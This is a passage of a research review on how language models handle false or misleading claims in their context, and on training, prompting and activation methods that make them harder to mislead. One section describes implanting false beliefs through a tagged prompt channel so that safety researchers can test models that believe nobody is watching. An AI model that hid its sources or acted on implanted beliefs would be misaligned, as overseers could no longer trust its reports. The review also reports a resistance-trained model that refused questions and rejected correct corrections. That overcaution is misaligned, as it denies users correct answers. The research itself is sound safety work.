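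*Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) covered a much larger group of 194,438 people from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they leaned towards doubt, as they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Sultan and colleagues found almost no lean in either direction, perhaps because they looked at a narrower set of experiments.

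The participants knew they were judging accuracy, which probably made them more careful than they would be while scrolling through a feed. Ye and colleagues found a similar contrast in research on repetition, where the effect was 0.17 for news headlines and 0.41 for ordinary statements.

These figures aren't comparable to the flip rates of models. The people judged headlines that real outlets or websites had published. The models often read passages designed to contradict them, and many of the prompts didn't ask whether the passage was accurate.

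In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) offer a reason why people might lean towards doubt. Speakers sometimes gain by misleading their listeners, so listening would not be worthwhile if people believed everything they heard. They argue that people therefore have mental abilities for filtering what others tell them. Listeners can consider whether the speaker is ignorant or dishonest, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. If it doesn't fit, they can doubt the claim, trust the speaker less, or change their mind.

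### Giving people and models the same task

Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one part of this vigilance in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* A salesperson on commission has a reason to exaggerate, so a listener should give their recommendation less weight than the same one from a friend with nothing to gain. The researchers gave language models controlled experiments from cognitive science and compared their responses with those of people and with a mathematical model of how a rational listener would treat a biased speaker. The language models discounted biased sources much as people do.

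The language models' judgements followed the rational model far less closely with real sponsored adverts. The researchers think the extra material distracted the models from the speaker's motives. A prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives brought their judgements much closer to the rational model. The language models could therefore take account of a motive when the task made it obvious, but often didn't otherwise. Similarly, they correct false statements more often when someone asks whether the statements are true.

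Few studies directly compare people and models on repetition. Griffin and colleagues found the closest match between people and a model on any of these factors, although the effect was about twice as large in GPT-3 as in people. But GPT-3 is several generations old, and only one of the four newer models that Bouleimen and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern.

Matching averages can also hide differences between individuals. A thousand people differ in age, politics and knowledge, while a thousand runs of GPT-3 all use the same weights.

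### Do people and models share the causes?

The main explanation of the repetition effect in people is fluency. People find a repeated statement easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. Clearer colour contrast and a source whose name is easy to pronounce also make a claim easier to process and raise belief in it. Hassan and Barber point out that fluent statements are often true in everyday life, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. According to Ye and colleagues, the effect can reverse if people learn to associate fluency with falsehood.

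Another explanation, the referential theory, is that people judge a statement as truer if its parts fit together well in memory. Reading that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed strengthens the links between crocodiles, sleep and closed eyes. This explains why a reworded statement can have the same effect as an exact repeat.

Language models have something like fluency, because text becomes more predictable to them once it has appeared in the context. But a model can repeat "6 pm" just because those words have become more probable, without judging whether they are true. Wan, Wallace and Klein also found that how easy a passage was to read made no difference to whether models sided with it, which counts against a close match with people. Readability is only one kind of ease, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether models are more likely to judge a claim true when its source has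 a name that is easy to pronounce.

Memory is a clearer difference between people and models. A person who rates a statement weeks after reading it has to remember where it came from. Nieman Lab's extracts describe people who had read that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed and at first rejected the claim that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open. A week later, both claims seemed truer to them than a new one, presumably because they remembered only that they had read something about crocodiles and their eyes.

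When Schuster and colleagues printed the same account's table twice, the models gave weight to the second table even though it added nothing. Forgetting can't be the reason, because everything the models needed to recognize the repetition was still in their context.

Forgetting doesn't fully explain why repetition raises belief in people either. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, and repetition raised belief each time. In Ye and colleagues' data, the effect was 0.46 with no delay. The sleeper effect, by contrast, depends on people losing the connection between a claim and its source, so a model reading one complete text shouldn't show it. Something similar could happen if an assistant summarises a long conversation to save space, because the summary might keep "the museum closes at 6 pm"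 but drop "according to an anonymous forum post", which gave the model a reason to doubt the claim.

If models don't share the human causes, they may behave similarly because they imitate people. People write more respectfully about government agencies than about anonymous accounts, and a model trained to predict their writing may learn to treat the two differently. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may pick up many human biases this way. Imitation would explain why base models, before any training as assistants, already give more weight to confident claims. It doesn't easily explain why models accept a single contrary sentence so readily, since people often defend their views stubbornly in writing.

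Training a model to be helpful is another possible cause. Bian and colleagues found that OpenAI's models became more sensitive to opinions in the prompt between an early instruction-following model and ChatGPT. The models differed in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. Huang and colleagues also attribute some biases to this kind of training, such as a preference for the first option in a list. Their three models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. This bias fell sharply when the models were told that order didn't matter, but a similar instruction about errors of judgement made those errors slightly worse. Different biases may therefore have different causes, although none of these tests involved false claims in context.

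Copying may explain much of the rest. Many models contain attention heads that find an earlier appearance of a word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. These heads help a model keep names and figures consistent in a long document, whether or not the document is true. Copying would explain why a second identical table has such a strong effect, and why merely mentioning an answer makes a model more likely to give it. Copying can't explain why models prefer a registry to a social media account when each supplies one table.

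These causes can operate together, and similar results in people and models don't show which one is responsible. For example, Nieman Lab's extracts report that a warning weakens the effect of repetition in people only if it comes before they see the claims, although Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit at either point. An early warning might also work better for a model, but for a different reason. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, so a warning at the end of a document can't change how the model processed the false claim, only what it does with the claim afterwards.

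## Can a model be trained to trust the right claims?

Developers can try to make models harder to mislead by changing their prompts, training or internal activity. Any of these changes could also make a model reject true information, so a remedy needs to be tested on both false and true claims.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, combine the two in a measure they call situated faithfulness. They ask each question once with a document that gives the right answer and once with a document that gives a wrong one, then average the model's accuracy:

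$$\mathrm{SF}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{true}}+\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{false}}}{2}$$

Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions from memory. If it always follows the document, it scores 100% with true documents and 0% with false ones, an average of 50%. If it ignores every document, it scores 80% with either kind. If it could always tell which documents were true, it would score 100% with true documents and 80% with false ones, an average of 90%, because a false document can't help with questions the model doesn't know.

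On these questions, a model that ignores all documents scores almost as high as one that judges them perfectly. If the model knew only 40% of the answers, ignoring documents would score 40% and perfect judgement would score 70%. A fair test therefore needs plenty of questions that the model can't answer alone. Huang and colleagues included some about obscure subjects and some whose answers change over time.

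### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. In 2025, researchers wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, leading chatbots routinely explained the invented term as if it were real. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors nearly in half.

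Every case contained an invented term, so the warning was always justified. Mount Sinai gives no figure for how the same warning affected the chatbots' answers about real information. Replacing the invented disease with a rare but real one would show whether the warning made the chatbots express doubt about real diseases too. Detecting an invented term is also a special case because it depends on recognizing that the term is unfamiliar, whereas a wrong drug dose looks like any other dose.

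General warnings have helped less with other kinds of false claim. They only partly protected models from the false medical claims in MedMisBench and from the repeated tables used by Schuster and colleagues.

Wan and colleagues tried a more specific warning. A second model, the analyst, reads each piece of fabricated evidence and describes the intent behind it, such as selective citation or misleading framing. The main model sees this description before the evidence. The table shows average belief in the subtlest false claims, on a scale of 1 to 5, for each model used as the analyst.

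| Model rating the claim | No analyst | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

Across all three kinds of claim, belief fell by an average of 31.8% when GPT-4.1 was the analyst and 11.0% when Qwen2.5-72B was. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, which may have made it unusually good at describing the tricks in it. People defending real systems will rarely know which model a forger used, so the other two columns are a better guide for them. The fabricated evidence had raised GPT-5's belief in the subtlest claims by 1.97 points. Warnings from GPT-4.1 undid 56% of that rise, and warnings from Qwen undid 20%.

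It is less clear that the analyst can detect deception. To check that a model could recognise the intent behind fabricated evidence, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each piece supported its claim directly, supported it indirectly or opposed it. GPT-5 classified about 99% as supporting the claim. But a genuine announcement on the city's website would support a 6 pm closing just as plainly as a forged one. The check shows that GPT-5 can identify whether a text supports a claim, which is much easier than judging whether the text is honest.

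All the claims in the study were false, so an analyst that attached a warning to everything would have done well. Experts rated the warnings 4.22 out of 5 for usefulness to people on social media, but those warnings were also about fabricated evidence. It is not known how much true information the warnings would lead a model to refuse.

### Comparing the document with memory

Instead of only warning the model, Huang and colleagues had it compare the document with its own knowledge. In the fullest version, the model:

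1. answers the question from memory;
2. answers it again from the document alone;
3. explains how sure it is of its own answer, and which facts support it;
4. checks the document against those facts and chooses between the answers.

A shorter version includes only a warning that the document may be wrong, and puts the document after the question. In pilot tests, this order made the model rely more on what it had learned in training. Huang and colleagues also tried fixed rules, such as keeping the model's own answer if that answer's probability is above 50% and otherwise using the document's answer.

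Letting the model reason for itself raised scores by up to 24.2 points for GPT-4o and 17.8 for GPT-4o mini, compared with only supplying the document. Fixed rules worked better for the smaller Llama-3-8B, perhaps because it was worse at weighing the two answers. Huang and colleagues built one set of questions from factual mistakes in Reddit posts, so the tests included false passages written by people as well as by models.

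A method can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy with true documents. An average gain of 24 points could mean that accuracy rose by 24 points with both false and true documents, or that it rose by 60 with false documents and fell by 12 with true ones. A method with the second result would be a poor choice for a search tool that mostly returns accurate pages.

Huang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to make this comparison. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable. When the model's own answer was wrong, they gave it a correct document. The better response was the model's explanation of why the document was right, and the worse response was the explanation it gave after they told it, falsely, that the document was wrong. When the model's own answer was right, they did the reverse. The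 training raised scores by an average of 8.9 points, and the improvement extended to question sets they hadn't used in training.

### Learning when to give in

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, show what happens when training covers only one side of the problem. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. Some tried to persuade the other model with logic, emotion or credentials, while others accepted or resisted its argument. Each alternative started a new branch of the conversation, and the researchers scored every reply *y* by what followed from it:

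$$s(y)=\text{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in c(y)}s(y')$$

Here correct(*y*) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and *c*(*y*) is the set of replies that directly follow it. A right answer followed by two more right answers scores 3, while a wrong answer followed by one right answer scores 1. If these were alternative replies at the same point in a conversation, training would favour the first.

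Most of the examples rewarded resistance, so the researchers removed some of those to balance resistance and acceptance. They also trained versions on resistance alone and on acceptance alone. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The last column comes from the test by Xu and colleagues in which an opponent argues for a false answer over several turns.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Adopted misinformation |
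|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

The model trained on resistance did best in the last column, but it rejected nearly every right correction, and in some training runs it refused to answer questions at all. Even before anyone challenged it, it answered only 43.9% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model. Its results also varied widely between runs.

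Balanced training made the 70B model better both at keeping right answers and at accepting right corrections. When a user wrote "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%. The smaller Mistral-7B kept more of its right answers (53.0%, up from 25.3%) but accepted fewer right corrections (59.2%, down from 65.6%).

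Balanced training also helped when models worked together. When a 70B model without this training discussed questions with a weaker 8B model, their final accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which model spoke first. Training the 70B model removed most of this difference and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what determined whether a trained Llama-3.1-8B gave in to another speaker. The probabilities the model assigned to the two answers predicted its choice about 96% of the time, and how confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on its own probabilities protects a model well against confident nonsense, but leaves it vulnerable to plausible falsehoods and could lead it to reject true news. A model that found it improbable that the year was 2025, as Gemini 3 did in Karpathy's test, might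 keep rejecting the date.

These conversations also didn't indicate whether a claim came from a user or a document. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* adds that distinction. The researchers fine-tuned two models on questions that came with a user's claim, a document's claim, both or neither, in every combination of right and wrong. For comparison, they trained the same models on questions without any claims.

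| Model and training | Accuracy with true claims | Accuracy with false claims | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 96.7% | 10.7% | 18% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, questions only | 96.7% | 21.4% | 31% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B, with claims | 89.6% | 51.7% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama3-8B, none | 93.6% | 16.1% | 25% | 86% |
| Llama3-8B, questions only | 90.4% | 27.3% | 38% | 79% |
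| Llama3-8B, with claims | 85.8% | 44.3% | 59% | 65% |

Training with claims made both models much harder to mislead, but they then rejected about a third of right corrections. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the claims they read are false. If *f* is the share of false claims, a model's overall accuracy is

$$A=(1-f)\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{true}}+f\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{false}}$$

Training with claims makes Qwen3-8B more accurate than training on questions alone only if more than about 19% of the claims are false. For Llama3-8B, the threshold is about 21%. If 5% of claims were false, Qwen3-8B would score 92.9% after training on questions alone and 87.7% after training with claims.

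Most of the added resistance also seems to be caution. Qwen3-8B's *d′*, which measures how well it tells right claims from false ones separately from how cautious it is, is about 0.7 after training on questions alone and 0.8 after training with claims. (This counts every abandoned right answer as acceptance of the false claim.) With claims in training, the model accepted 65% of right corrections instead of 88%, and gave up 33% of its right answers instead of 69%. Greater caution alone would have lowered the 69% to about 38%, so training with claims improved the model's judgement only a little.

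The fine-tuning did not clearly harm the models' general abilities. Their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, changed by −0.9 to +2.1 points, and their scores on hard mathematics problems changed by less. But the training and test claims followed similar short templates, so the models might not do as well with long web pages.

### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues designed their training to fix one specific mistake, which is giving a claim more weight because it appears twice. They start with two tables that disagree about one fact, each with a named source, and use two copies of the same model. The first copy, the teacher, stays frozen. The second, the student, learns in these steps:

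1. The teacher reads the two tables and divides its probability between the two answers.
2. The student reads the same tables, but with one of them repeated.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that it answers as if nothing had been repeated.
4. The student also reads the original two tables, and training keeps its probabilities close to the teacher's there too.

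The last step stops the student from losing its preferences between sources. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, has one term for each of these aims:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_U)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_R)\big)$$

Here *f*ₜ is the teacher, *f*ₛ is the student, *C*ᵤ is the prompt without repetition and *C*ᵣ is the prompt with it. *D*ₖₗ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero if they match. Schuster and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so the repetition term has four times the weight of the other term.

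Suppose the teacher gives a registry's answer a probability of 70%. The student also gives it 70% when nothing is repeated, but only 40% when a social media table appears twice. The first term is zero and the second is about 0.18, so the loss is about 0.15. If training raises that 40% to 65%, the loss falls below 0.01.

Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on 1,500 pairs of tables about 12 invented subjects, with newspapers and individual people as the sources. They finished with 200 training steps on the first term alone to strengthen the original preferences. They then tested the model on 361 other subjects, with governments and social media accounts as the sources. They also added an instruction to consider credibility, so the results reflect both the training and the instruction.

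When a government table was compared with one that had no source, repeating a table shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points before training and 9.6 points after, a reduction of 79.2%. Without repetition, the model's preference for the government table fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so it kept 72.5% of its original preference. When the other table came from a social media account, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government table rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

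The facts were invented, so these numbers can't measure how many true claims the model would now reject. The method also assumes that the teacher's preferences are worth keeping. If the teacher trusts a bad source, the student learns to trust it too.

A more serious risk is that the model will undervalue real agreement. The training examples contained copies but no independent reports, so they didn't train the model to tell the two apart. After training, it treated two tables from two accounts more like a single table that named both. That is correct if one account copied the other, but not if each checked the museum for itself. Training on both copies and independent reports, with different correct answers for each, might teach a model to look for signs of copying.

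### Reinforcement learning for a trusted channel

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used this method to train a model to trust one part of its prompt more. The aim was to help safety researchers test how models behave when they believe something false, such as that nobody is testing them.

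The researchers first fine-tuned models on documents about invented facts, putting each fact in a special tag before its document. They then measured how often a model acted on a new tagged fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The researchers then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which they gave an answer a reward of 1 if the model acted on the tagged fact and never named the tag as its source, and 0 otherwise.

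Some developers may want a channel that a model trusts more than the rest of its context. This experiment suggests that training can create one, but also that the trust may spread to text outside it. When false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, the trained models showed weaker internal signs of falsity than the original model. This doesn't prove that they accepted more untagged claims, but a developer would need to check whether they did.

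The reward also discouraged the model from naming its source. A model that wrote "the prompt gives 6 pm" before using that time would have received no reward. An assistant needs a reward that favours the right answer whether the supplied fact is true or false, and that doesn't penalise saying where the fact came from.

### Removing the authority direction

Kumar and Chopra tried to reduce deference to sources without retraining the model. They recorded the average activations for three kinds of prompt: no source (μ_N), a verified source giving the correct answer (μ_C), and the same source giving the wrong answer (μ_W). They added the two changes caused by the source to get what they call the authority direction:

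$$v_{\text{auth}}\propto(\mu_C-\mu_N)+(\mu_W-\mu_N)$$

They then subtracted any part of this direction that overlapped with the model's general assistant persona, and removed what remained while the model read a false claim from a verified source. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer on trivia and on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Model | Trivia, before and after | PIQA, before and after |
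|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.7% → 5.2% | 57.3% → 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59.9% → 44.0% | 87.6% → 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 83.4% → 64.0% | 96.2% → 78.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% → 53.3% | 89.0% → 66.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 58.7% → 55.8% | 97.7% → 97.1% |

Removing the source direction nearly eliminated the problem in Qwen3.5, helped moderately in three models and did almost nothing in Gemma-4. The direction came from trivia questions, so the PIQA results show that it isn't specific to one kind of question. In a related test that put the false claim in a block of retrieved text, removing the direction lowered the rate of wrong answers by about 20 to 31 percentage points in the same four models.

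Removing the direction may also weaken the models' response to correct sources, which Kumar and Chopra didn't test. The formula for the direction combines the effect of a source that is right with the effect of one that is wrong, so the direction represents endorsement in general.

They checked the models' general abilities with 300 questions from MMLU-Pro and 200 school mathematics problems. Changes in accuracy ranged from −4.0 to +0.5 points, and none was statistically significant. However, the samples were small enough that the tests could have missed real losses of 6 to 14 points. The questions also came without any outside document, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can still learn from one.

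### Teaching a model which sources are reliable

A model might learn from its training data which sources to trust, if claims from some sources fit the rest of the data better than claims from others. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and put one of two meaningless tags before each name's definition.

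In the first stage of training, the model read definitions that linked names to people, along with questions and answers about those people. Each definition had one of two tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and those with the second never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag said xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". In the second stage, the model read definitions of new names under both tags, with no questions or answers to show which were reliable.

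The model later answered questions about the new names better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned more from a source that had been right before, although nobody had told it what the tags meant. The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size and the reliability of the tag. It disappeared when the random name came after the real one in the definition.

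When the researchers asked directly who a name stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. This doesn't fit the simple account, and they couldn't explain it. The experiment measured what the model learned in training, so it doesn't show whether the model would give more weight to a reliable source that appeared only in its context.

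Telling a model that a document is false may reduce the model's belief in it less than expected. After reading a paper on "negation neglect", in which models learn a claim despite a label denying it, LessWrong user gabeorosan ran informal fine-tuning experiments. Starting a document with "The document below is false" had little effect on how much the model came to believe the document's claims. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or adding a credible expert's denial, reduced belief significantly. gabeorosan thinks this is because these framings look more like text in the model's original training data.

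This is one person's experiment, but the explanation fits the results with tags. A model can learn what a label means if the label has predicted something in earlier text. Novels and expert rebuttals are common in ordinary writing, but few documents begin with a statement that everything below is false.

### Designing the training and the tests

The resistance-only model shows most clearly why training should reward accuracy on both true and false claims. A model rewarded only for rejecting false claims can maximize its reward by rejecting every claim. The reward should also reflect how often false claims occur when the model is in use and how much harm each mistake would do.

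Researchers also need to vary the source and the truth of a claim independently. If every false claim in the training data came from a forum and every true one from a government registry, a model could score perfectly using only the source label. It would then accept any error in the registry. Kumar and Chopra recommend holding the claim fixed while changing who makes it, and separately changing whether it is correct.

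A test can make each source right half the time to isolate the effect of its label. Training on the same data would teach a model that labels don't indicate reliability. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a museum closes at 5 pm, and the only other possibility is 6 pm. If a registry is right 95% of the time, its report of 6 pm should raise the chance of that time from 20% to about 83%. The same report from a forum that is right 60% of the time should raise it to only about 27%. So the best answer is 6 pm after reading the registry and 5 pm after reading the forum. But if both sources are right half the time in training, the best answer is always 5 pm. Training data should therefore include true and false claims from every source, in proportions that match how reliable each source is.

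Tests should also report deference to users separately from deference to sources. Averaging the two would make GPT-5.4 look moderately easy to mislead in both cases, although only the verified source increased its wrong answers.
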